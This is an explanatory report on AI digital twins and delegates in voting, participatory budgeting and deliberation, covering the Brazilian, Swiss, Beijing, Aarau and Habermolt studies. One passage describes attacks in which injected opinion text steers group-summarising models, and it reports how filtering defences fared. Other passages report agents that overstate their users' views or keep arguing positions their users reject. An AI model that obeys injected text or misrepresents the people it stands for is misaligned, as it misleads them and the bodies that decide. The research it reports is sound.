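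In those races, the advice depends heavily on who has put material online. In the New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned that the tools probably favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. Rand avoided this problem in his own school board election by giving an AI system an hour-long video of a candidates' forum, so that the source included every candidate who took part, and asking who best matched his values. He then checked the picks with friends who knew local politics better than he did.

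## Brazil's augmented democracy experiment: predicting a citizen's vote

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a personal software agent that would learn their political preferences and use them to take a position on every proposal. He called this augmented democracy. Citizens wouldn't have to mark their own ballots, as the American voters who consulted chatbots in 2026 still did. An ordinary election offers a few party programmes, each combining many policies, because few people could judge hundreds of policies one by one. With an agent to judge each policy, a citizen could support one party's tax plan and another's climate plan.

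A personal AI agent has to represent only its owner, whereas an elected AI politician would have to represent everybody at once. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis on Hidalgo's idea, reports that a candidate billed as an AI mayor in the Japanese city of Tama got 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. To represent its owner, a personal agent must predict how the owner would vote. Researchers call a model built from one person's data for this purpose a digital twin.

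### What 267 Brazilians chose

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. During the campaign, a website called Brazucracia had asked volunteers to choose between two policies at a time from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies. The 67 policies formed 2,211 possible pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each, and gave their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. More of them were on the left than on the right, so the results are weak evidence about Brazilians in general.

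The researchers turned each choice made by half of the participants into a training example with a short description of the person, the two policies and the person's answer. They further trained six models on these examples, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small open models, and then asked each model to predict the other half's choices. Meta's LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon about 69%. Random guessing would be right half the time. Without the extra training, the models always picked the policy listed first.

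In this test, the models saw a description of each person but none of that person's own choices. Two young left-wing men with degrees living in Rio de Janeiro would get identical predictions on every pair. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can predict the choices of a type of person, but Hidalgo's proposal requires predicting the choices of each individual.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose policies from Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same programme, where the rule can't predict a choice.

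But the bundle rule is easy to beat. Some policies are popular with almost everyone, and the study doesn't report how accurate it would be to always pick the policy that the training half preferred. If that method scored 70%, most of the models would have learned very little about differences between people.

Some predictions also depended on which policy was listed first. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon usually gave the same answer in either order, but the other models did so less often, in some cases less than 70% of the time. This is odd behavior for a proxy, since the order of the options carries no information about the person it represents.

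### How accurate twins can get the result wrong

An election adds up everyone's votes, so the researchers also tested whether the models could improve an estimate of what the whole group wanted. They scored each policy by its win rate, the share of its pairings that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times participants chose policy i over policy j. They then compared the win rates from a small sample with those from all 267 people, using R², the square of the correlation between the two. A sample of 5%, about 13 people, gave an R² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised it to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 points. Predictions can therefore help a survey that has too few respondents. Taking the majority answer of all the models worked no better than using a single one, perhaps because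 they made similar mistakes, as the chatbots did in Japan.

R² shows whether the predicted win rates rise and fall with the real ones, but not whether the predicted level of support is right. In a yes-or-no vote, that level decides the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support a proposal, and each voter's twin has a 75% chance of voting as the voter would. On average, 45 supporters' twins and 10 opponents' twins vote yes. The proposal still passes with 55% of the vote, but its lead is 10 points instead of 20.

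Now suppose the twins are right about every opponent and wrong about a quarter of the supporters. They match 85 voters instead of 75, but only 45 twins vote yes, so the proposal fails.

In general, if a share s of voters support a proposal, and the twins are right about a share a of supporters and a share b of opponents, then

accuracy = a·s + b·(1 − s)

predicted support = a·s + (1 − b)·(1 − s).

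Errors about opponents add yes votes and errors about supporters remove them, so the outcome depends on how many there are of each. If the twins predict both groups equally well, and better than a coin toss, a majority in a large electorate stays a majority, but it may miss a higher threshold. For example, a proposal with 70% support that needs two-thirds would get only 60% of the vote if the twins were 75% accurate for both groups.

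Small differences in accuracy between groups can change the result of a close vote. If twins correctly predicted the votes of 75% of opponents and 70% of supporters, a proposal would need more than about 55.6% support to pass. All six Brazilian models predicted left-wing participants' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. They also did better for people with a university education. Proposals popular with conservatives, or with people who hadn't been to university, would therefore tend to lose more votes to error than they gained. Tests on participatory budgets have shown that some voting rules reduce the effect of such errors.

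### From citizens to parties

Gudiño-Rosero worried that a detailed political profile of every citizen could become a tool for surveillance or manipulation. In the second part of his thesis, he therefore built twins of Swiss political parties from public records. For each of 138 members of parliament, a language model organised speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023 into a map of which policies the member had supported and whom those policies affected. An agent representing the member could search that map.

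Each party's twin then drafted statements on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, and revised them over five rounds of feedback from the members' agents. Gudiño-Rosero compared these statements with the parties' own press releases by counting how many of a party's factions each one represented well. The twins' statements represented more factions than the press releases on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist Die Mitte, but on only 7 of 11 for the right-wing SVP and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

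This is weak evidence that the twins represented the parties better. The agents that scored the statements were the same ones whose feedback had shaped them, and no member of parliament took part. The correlation between ratings based on the agents' records and ratings based on members' speeches in debates on the same proposals was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the SVP. The agents also received each member's actual vote, because Gudiño-Rosero thought no legislator would let software vote alone on national decisions. The study therefore can't show whether the agents would have predicted those votes.

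The thesis also examines manipulation, though it tests models that summarise a group's opinions, not the twins. Each test replaced one participant's opinion with text written to steer the model. For the model Gudiño-Rosero studied most closely, this changed the group's apparent position in 57.9% of cases, and evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Filtering combined with further training cut the figure to 20.2%, but it also changed about 15% of summaries when there was no attack. A filter that caught 99% of the attacks lowered the figure only to 47.7% when used alone, which suggests that the model often misjudged the majority even after the attack was removed.

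These attacks were simple, and Gudiño-Rosero expects real attackers to study any published defence. A twin that read only its owner's profile would give them few openings, but it also has to read the proposals it votes on. The people who write these have a motive to manipulate the twin, because they want their proposals to pass.

### Ninety-two residents in Beijing

The Brazilian models used only a few facts about each person. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues at Renmin University of China tested how much a life story adds. They interviewed 92 residents of an urban community for about two hours each. Old North Whale Review's *Will AI Become Your Delegate in Democracy?* places the community in Beijing. The residents talked about their childhoods, work, marriages and neighbours, and answered 50 questions on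 local matters such as parking and who should pay for a new lift.

For the main test, the researchers chose the 60 residents with the most complete answers. They gave 18 language models each resident's life story and answers to some of the questions, then asked the models to predict the rest. The best model was right 49.7% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on residents' answers reached 51.6%, at about a sixteenth of the cost. Larger models did no better than medium-sized ones, so the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information about each person.

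The researchers' results give some reason to doubt that more information would solve the problem. They trained and tested the small model with every combination of life stories and earlier answers, including neither, and the worst combination scored 46.5%. The model given no information about the individual therefore scored at least 46.5%, so everything the residents had revealed about themselves added at most 5.1 points. The 51.6% is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 720 training set-ups by their scores on the test questions.

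Chen and colleagues have nevertheless put a working system online. A residents' committee can write a survey, have simulated residents answer it, receive a report on the likely objections and revise its policy without contacting anyone. The researchers say the system should help officials ask better questions, not answer on residents' behalf. In their own example, one ground-floor resident who refuses to share the cost can block a lift that everyone else in the building has agreed to fund. A simulation that is wrong half the time could easily miss that resident. If it does identify them, the committee can use the prediction to address the objection or to pressure the person likely to make it.

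### What an accuracy of 85% means

A much higher figure, 85%, often appears in discussions of digital twins. It comes from an early version of Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the 85% is a normalised figure and not the share of answers that the twins got right:

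normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

If a twin matches 68% of someone's answers, and that person repeats 80% of them two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, though the twin is still wrong about almost a third of the answers. Dividing by consistency is sensible because a model shouldn't be expected to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat, but it also makes poor methods look good. The table uses results from the current version of the study, which ran most of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5. The last column places each method on a scale from always giving the most common answer (0%) to matching the person's own consistency (100%).

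| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Open model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

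A method that treats everyone identically therefore has a normalised accuracy of 75%. The ratio can exceed 100%. Suppose people have a stable view on a yes-or-no question but accidentally give the opposite answer 10% of the time. They will agree with their earlier answers 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gave their stable view would match 90% of their answers, so its normalised accuracy would be about 110%.

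The interviews helped even on the stricter measure. Twins given both interviews and surveys matched the person they represented 73% of the time and a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were closer to the generic simulation than to the person.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for models given only demographic facts and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9% because the measure gives partial credit for close answers. For example, answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 counts as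 83% accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers averaged 0.20.

The two studies probably differ mainly in how closely the test questions resembled the information the twins were given. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the remaining ones still covered familiar topics such as religion and trust in institutions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for guessing another four in ten. Peng and colleagues used profiles consisting largely of personality tests, and their studies asked about topics those tests barely covered. Similarly, when Park and colleagues had people play games for real money, interviews and surveys didn't help predict how people played, and the twins' predictions were no better than assuming that everyone would choose the average.

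If a twin's owner has talked about religion and family, the twin should therefore predict their vote more accurately in a referendum on abortion than in one on a new tram line. Voters most need help with local and technical questions, but a profile is least likely to contain the answers to these.

The more accurate twins still distorted the group's opinions. The average correlation between political ideology and opinions on particular issues was 0.26 among the people Park and colleagues interviewed, 0.38 among their twins, and 0.57 among twins built from demographic facts alone. An electorate of twins would therefore divide more neatly into left and right than the people it represented. It would include fewer voters who agree with one side on taxes and the other on immigration, the people Hidalgo's plan to break up party bundles was mainly meant to help.

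### Voters without a settled view

The participants in that study changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may never have had a firm opinion, but a twin has to vote one way or the other for both groups.

Suppose 1,000 similar voters are unsure about a proposal, and each has a 55% chance of voting yes. The best prediction for each is yes, which will be right 55% of the time. But if all their AI twins vote yes, the result is 1,000 to 0, whereas the voters themselves would have split about 550 to 450. If the twins instead voted at random with the same odds, the total would be about right, but each twin would match its voter only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Designers therefore have to choose between predicting each voter as well as possible and getting the overall result right. A twin could also abstain when it is unsure, but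 then the people with the least settled opinions would go unrepresented.

A profile can also become outdated when its owner changes their mind. Chen and colleagues recorded each resident's views once, and they suggest repeating the interviews to keep the profiles current. But even a recent profile can't reflect an argument its owner hasn't heard yet. Burke's objection to binding instructions applies here too, since a twin built before a campaign would vote as its owner would have voted at that time.

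Regular use could make this worse. Gudiño-Rosero fears that people who trust their twins will stop trying to understand what they vote on. They would then form fewer new opinions for the twin to learn from, and its predictions would rely increasingly on old answers. Better predictions also wouldn't answer Lazar and Manuali's objection, in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and shouldn't be automated.

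A twin could be more useful if it voted only on proposals where its prediction was fairly certain and asked its owner about the rest. The owner's answers would keep the profile up to date, and the owner would still have to think about some proposals. This depends on the twin being able to identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, and average accuracy doesn't measure that. The questions it passed on would also tend to be the ones its owner had thought about least, so the owner might well ask a chatbot about them.

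## Participatory budgeting: AI ballots for residents who do not vote

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside part of its budget, and residents propose projects and vote on which to fund. This is a harder test for a digital twin than a yes-or-no vote because a ballot can list dozens of projects, but a wrong ballot may do less damage because many projects can win. The practice began in Brazil in 1989, and over 7,500 cities now use it, according to the City of Cambridge in Massachusetts. Polish law requires larger cities to spend at least 0.5% of their budgets this way. MacRae (2025) reports in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* that Kraków residents chose 163 projects from 1,100 proposals in 2024, with 46 million złoty (€10.8 million) to spend, and that an earlier vote turned a car park into a public park.

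Typically only 4 to 10% of a city's residents vote in participatory budgeting, according to *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023). Some researchers have therefore asked whether AI systems could fill in ballots for the rest.

### How models' ballots differed from people's

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same ballot that 180 students had filled in. It listed 24 projects for Zurich, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs, and set a total budget of 60,000 francs. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both now superseded, each cast 180 ballots.

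When the students could approve as many projects as they liked, they chose anywhere from two to all 24. GPT-4 usually approved about five and LLaMA-2 about seven. The students worried least about cost, while LLaMA-2 tended to pick the cheaper projects. The models' ballots were also more alike than the students'. With no information about the voter except that they were a student in Zurich, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, and LLaMA-2 favoured projects for children. A higher randomness setting made the ballots more varied but no more accurate. Reversing the project numbers moved some of GPT-4's least popular projects up the ranking.

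The researchers then gave each model a persona, a short description of one student's district, favourite kind of project and attitude to cost. On ballots limited to five projects, picking at random would match about one of the student's choices. GPT-4 matched roughly one and a half without a persona and a little over two with one. But the students gave only about half their votes to their own district or favourite category, and GPT-4 with a persona gave more. The persona helped it predict the students' interests but made it underestimate their willingness to support other people's.

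### The method of equal shares

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. A majority with similar tastes can therefore take the whole budget. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter chose. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the count:

1. Divide the budget B by the number of voters n, so that each voter has B/n to spend.
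2. Drop every project that its supporters can't afford with the money they have left.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes. Supporters with no money left don't count, and those who can pay only part of an equal contribution count as a fraction of a vote.
4. Split the cost as evenly as possible among the supporters, then go back to step 2 until nobody can afford anything more.

This can leave money unspent, so the count usually starts from a notional budget somewhat larger than the real one.

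Suppose ten people have €1,000 to spend. Six are cyclists and four are parents.

| Project | Cost | Cyclists' votes | Parents' votes | Most votes first | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lane | €600 | 6 | 0 | Funded | Funded |
| Bike shelter | €400 | 5 | 0 | Funded | Not funded |
| Playground | €400 | 0 | 4 | Not funded | Funded |

Under the usual rule, the lane and the shelter use up the budget and the parents get nothing. Under equal shares, everyone starts with €100. The lane has the most votes, so the six cyclists pay €100 each and have nothing left for the shelter. The four parents still have €400, which pays for the playground.

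The Swiss town of Aarau used the method of equal shares in 2023 to spend 50,000 francs. Residents' ballots funded 17 of 33 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded seven, according to *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The main loser was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project. About 34% of voters chose it, but it cost 40% of the budget, so their combined shares of the budget could not cover it. After the vote, 80% of the people surveyed preferred equal shares, up from 54% before. Only 41% thought it fair that popular projects could miss out this way. In 2025, Pruszków became the first Polish city to use the method for its entire citizens' budget (University of Warsaw, 2025).

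### How well AI ballots matched people and results

Aarau's organisers had surveyed residents about their views, and many of those residents then voted. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026) used these residents' survey answers and votes to compare AI ballots with real ones. They also used a practice vote from the survey, with five invented projects, and survey data on three American presidential elections. They simulated 363 elections in total.

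The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama3-8B. Each prompt described one voter and listed the options, and the prompts for the Aarau votes also included costs. A profile might describe a 49-year-old Swiss man with a master's degree and no children, then add his politics, the kinds of project he cared about and who he wanted them to benefit. In the Aarau votes, the models filled in several kinds of ballot, from choosing one project to distributing ten points.

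The researchers scored each AI ballot by taking pairs of options and checking whether it ranked the same one higher as the person's ballot did.

| Vote | Options | People simulated | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau's real vote | 33 projects | 505 | 5.7% |
| Aarau's practice vote | 5 projects | 3,314 | 28% |
| US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 candidates | About 17,000 | 84.5% |

The American figure is less impressive than it looks, because the profiles included party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote. The Aarau figures are very low. If ties counted as misses, backing four of the 33 projects at random would reproduce about 11% of a person's pairwise preferences, and backing two of five would reproduce 30%. Unless the researchers used a stricter score than this, the AI ballots contained little or no information about the individuals they represented. A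 neural network trained on some of the real ballots did only slightly better. The models were also less consistent than people when the form of the ballot changed, with choices that agreed 71 to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people.

The winners chosen by AI ballots and human ballots matched much more closely than the ballots themselves did. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, both proportional methods, the results matched by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule.

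Part of this gap comes from the number of winners. If 17 of 33 projects win, two lists of winners drawn at random will share about nine projects, or just over half. If seven win, they will share only one or two. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners, the gap narrowed to 22.8%. Cheap projects also need few supporters under equal shares, so many win with almost any set of ballots. The match between results is therefore good evidence that the rule is stable, but weak evidence that the AI ballots represented residents.

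### Why the counting rule limits the damage

*Mathematical fairness guarantees*, an explanation of the theory behind equal shares, gives a more precise reason for this stability. *Mathematical fairness guarantees* proves that a project P must win if the number of people who vote for it and nothing else is at least

n × cost(P) / B.

Each of these people starts with at least B/n, so together they have at least cost(P). They can't spend it on anything else, and the count can't end while they can still afford P. In the example, the threshold for the playground is 10 × 400 / 1,000 = 4, exactly the number of parents. The playground would still win if an AI system filled in all six cyclists' ballots and got every one wrong, whereas under the usual rule the playground's success would depend on those six ballots.

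Experiments disagree about how stable equal shares is in practice. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had more than 1,800 people vote online in four invented city elections. Counting only a quarter to a half of the ballots rarely changed the winners under equal shares, but results under the usual rule depended heavily on how many people took part. Boehmer and colleagues took real ballots and added or removed votes at random. On average, it took fewer of these changes to alter the result under equal shares than under the usual rule. In one Polish vote, altering 0.24% of the choices changed the result more than half the time.

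The second test is closer to what happens with AI ballots, which add wrong choices rather than just leaving votes out. But it counts losing one small project the same as losing the largest. Equal shares seems better at limiting how much money an error can redirect than at preventing any change. Neither test included shared errors like those of the chatbots in Japan.

Adding AI ballots also weakens the guarantee. Suppose ten AI ballots are added for residents who didn't vote, all supporting the lane and the shelter. Each of the 20 ballots is now worth €50, so the parents have €200, half the cost of the playground. The lane wins, the leftover money goes to the shelter, and the parents again get nothing.

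In a city where 8% of residents vote, AI ballots would control about 74% of the budget if cast for a quarter of the nonvoters, and 92% if cast for all of them. Adding a blank ballot, which supports no project, does not change the result under equal shares.

### Can AI ballots repair low turnout?

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether AI ballots could restore the result that fuller turnout would have produced. Their sample was 252 people who had voted in Aarau and answered surveys before and after the vote. They used the answers to identify people who seemed likely to abstain because of weak digital skills, little civic engagement or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some or all of them with AI ballots, and measured how far the result moved back towards the original.

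The AI ballots helped, especially when they represented likely abstainers. In the most favourable case, under equal shares, 94 AI ballots standing in for the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than AI ballots for randomly chosen voters. On average, though, ballots for likely abstainers helped to correct only 0.71 more projects than ballots for random voters under equal shares, and 0.47 more under the usual rule.

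Losing voters also changed the results little, so there was little for AI ballots to repair. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), a preprint of the study, reports the effect of removing Aarau voters at random without replacing them. The table gives the average number of projects that joined or left the list of winners.

| Voters removed | Equal shares | Most votes first |
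|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 85% | 2.5 | 4.8 |

In the five-project practice vote, the method of equal shares produced the same result with or without the likely abstainers, so AI ballots were not needed to restore it. A city worried about low turnout could therefore get much of the benefit of AI ballots by changing how it counts votes instead.

A more basic problem is that the "abstainers" in this test had all voted and completed two surveys, so the researchers had profiles to give the models and real ballots to check the results against. Actual non-voters leave no ballots and often no profiles. Leaving out the kinds of project people cared about reduced the match by 18.1%, more than leaving out any other information, and a city is unlikely to know these preferences for someone who never takes part. Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data, has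 about 8.5 million vote records, but the researchers couldn't use them to study the models' biases because they don't include voters' preferences. A model given only an age and a district would probably follow its own biases, as GPT-4 did with transport.

Some people also abstain on purpose. When Pournaras and colleagues asked 296 people in Aarau why they hadn't voted, 17.1% said they had no time, 12.8% had forgotten, 9.9% lacked information and 7.7% found the projects unappealing. People in the first two groups might welcome an AI ballot, though a reminder would help those who forgot and leave the decision to them. Someone who disliked the projects has chosen not to support them, and an AI ballot would spend that person's share on those projects anyway.

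Majumdar and colleagues exclude deliberate abstainers from their proposal and say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote. But a list of non-voters doesn't show who abstained deliberately, so the city would have to ask each person on it for permission. It would probably have the most trouble getting consent forms to the people who are hardest to reach with a ballot.

Those who agreed would also have to fill in a profile of their preferences. The Aarau survey covered nine kinds of project, six groups who might benefit, political views and much else, while the ballot only required people to divide ten points among at least three projects. Voting might well have been quicker than completing the survey. A profile would save time only if it were used for many votes, and it could go out of date in the meantime.

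Equal shares makes it easier to see what an AI ballot has done. In Winterthur, another Swiss city, the organisers of a 2025 vote on cultural funding gave voters receipts showing how their shares had been spent, a design that *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes. A resident who had agreed to an AI ballot could get a similar receipt and discover that the ballot had put €50 towards a cycle lane they didn't want. They could correct their profile before the next vote, but the city would already have committed the money.

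## Habermolt: sending an AI representative to a deliberation

In Aarau, the AI systems chose among 33 projects, each with a description and a price. In a discussion, the options change as people talk. Suppose a parent tells her AI representative that she wants to ban social media for children under 15 because she worries about their mental health. Another participant then points out that a ban would force every adult to prove their age online, which she has never considered. The representative can repeat what she said, which doesn't answer the point, or guess what she would say. A model that predicts a single vote, as in the Brazilian experiment, makes one guess about a fixed question. In a discussion, each reply affects what the others propose next, so one bad guess can lead to more.

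Habermolt, a public website that opened in 2026, lets people send AI representatives to group decisions. It builds on an earlier system in which people took part themselves.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows people the winning statements. They rank these themselves and write critiques of their favourite, which the system uses to draft a revised set.

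It counts the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose four people rank three statements A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. When three statements form a cycle like this, the method ignores the narrowest win, C's over A, which leaves A unbeaten.

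Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and disagreement fell after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones. That preference is modest, but no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest splitting a thousand people into 100 virtual tables of ten and merging the tables' statements in stages. Each participant would still have to write, read and rank, which took about 15 minutes per question in the experiments.

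### When a representative is as good as the person

A representative could save people that time, but only if it did the job about as well as they would. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a way to test this. They did not require a representative to write what the person would have written. That would be too strict, because differences in style may not affect the result. It could also be too lenient, because small differences in wording can grow over several rounds. They compared the outcomes instead:

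D = max L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

π\* describes how the real participants behave, and π̃ describes the same group with representatives replacing some or all of them. τ is the set of discussion rules, and ω is the final outcome. Q scores how much each participant likes that outcome, E is the average over many repetitions, and L measures the gap between the two sets of averages. The maximum is over all the rules and scorings considered, so a representative has to do well in the worst case. Jarrett and colleagues call D "representativity", although a lower value means better representation.

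They tested the idea on 1,662 discussions run with the Habermas Machine, involving 2,290 people in Britain. They trained two models, with one billion and 30 billion parameters, to take a participant's opinion on the question and write the critique that the participant would write after seeing the first group statement. One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's critique agreed with the group statement and added the same warning, while the smaller model's critique only expressed agreement.

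The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's, in discussions that were not in the models' training data. With the trained models, the final statements scored about as well as the originals. With untrained models, they scored clearly worse. But the scores were another language model's estimates of how much each participant would agree, not ratings from the participants. The researchers also used only one set of rules and one scoring model, so they did not look for the worst case in the formula.

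The criterion is weak in large groups, because if one person among a thousand hardly affects the outcome, a representative that says nothing will pass. The researchers found a hint of this even in groups of three to five. When they replaced only one critique, a model that rated how closely the new statement matched the original gave good and bad representatives similar ratings, probably because the Habermas Machine tends to disregard unusual critiques. The quality of the representatives mattered much more when the researchers replaced the whole group's critiques.

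Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulations that test rules before those rules are used with people. They warned against using the models as substitutes for human accountability.

### How Habermolt works

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a site that does send representatives to real discussions. A user first chats with an agent, which asks about the user's values and saves what seems important in a text file that serves as its memory. The user also decides how often the agent looks for new discussions. Each time it runs, the agent joins the ones where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews the user about that topic.

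The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Under its instructions, it should take a clear position in the first sentence and not hedge, or admit that it has none if the memory doesn't support one. It can read everyone else's opinions and propose a statement that the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The deliberation has no rounds and no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of the other agents' rankings until they next run, and recalculates the winner.

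The agents don't argue with one another. They can oppose a statement only by ranking it low or proposing another, so the parent's agent would never have to answer the point about age checks. Users provide the criticism. They can edit an opinion, a ranking or the memory at any time, ask the agent for a new version, or withdraw the opinion. The site also emails each user once a week about the recent action by their agent that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

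By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had given 2,404 opinions. Besides the social media ban, topics included whether employees should own their AI agents and whether democracy was a mistake, according to Product Hunt's *Habermolt*. Groups could also use it privately, for example to choose a restaurant. Low and colleagues don't report the users' ages, countries or politics, but people who try a site for AI agents are unlikely to be typical citizens.

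### Similar opinions and vague agreements

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory alone than when they drew on an interview about the topic. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and gives 1 for the closest match. Opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 when agents worked from memory and 0.649 after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747.

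This is suggestive evidence of homogenization, with the models' own tendencies filling gaps in the memory. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the interviewed users may already have had more distinctive views. Longer memories were associated with slightly less distinctive opinions.

Low and colleagues also used ten Habermolt discussions to compare its winning statements with statements produced in other ways. Two language models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each statement represented the agents better than a baseline that a single model wrote from the same opinions. They also rated how concrete each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Each cell gives GPT's result first and Claude's second.

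| How the statement was produced | Better than the baseline | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes it (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes it and has to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model proposes 15, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some supporters. The evidence for this depends on which AI model is judging. GPT rated the specific statement as much less representative than the baseline, but Claude rated it almost as highly as Habermolt's own. No user judged any of the statements.

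Both judges found Habermolt's winners vague, even though the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that favours statements nobody objects to. Volpe, a critic cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), makes a similar objection to the Habermas Machine, noting that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

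### Few users correct their agents

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had given an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest that people don't check on an agent when nothing depends on the result. They would have more reason to check if a town council's decision depended on it. AI delegates in online token-holder organisations could also go unchecked until after the vote.

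In the few corrections users made, some softened the agent's claims, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one complained of not understanding the opinion at all. The agents may overstate because the site instructs them not to hedge, which misrepresents any user who has doubts. Rewriting didn't always help. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

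Correcting an agent's memory affects only its future opinions. If the agent has made the same mistake in twenty discussions, its user has to find and fix each one. The site also can't distinguish correcting an error from changing one's mind, so it can't determine whether the original opinion was accurate when the agent gave it.

### What people think of being represented

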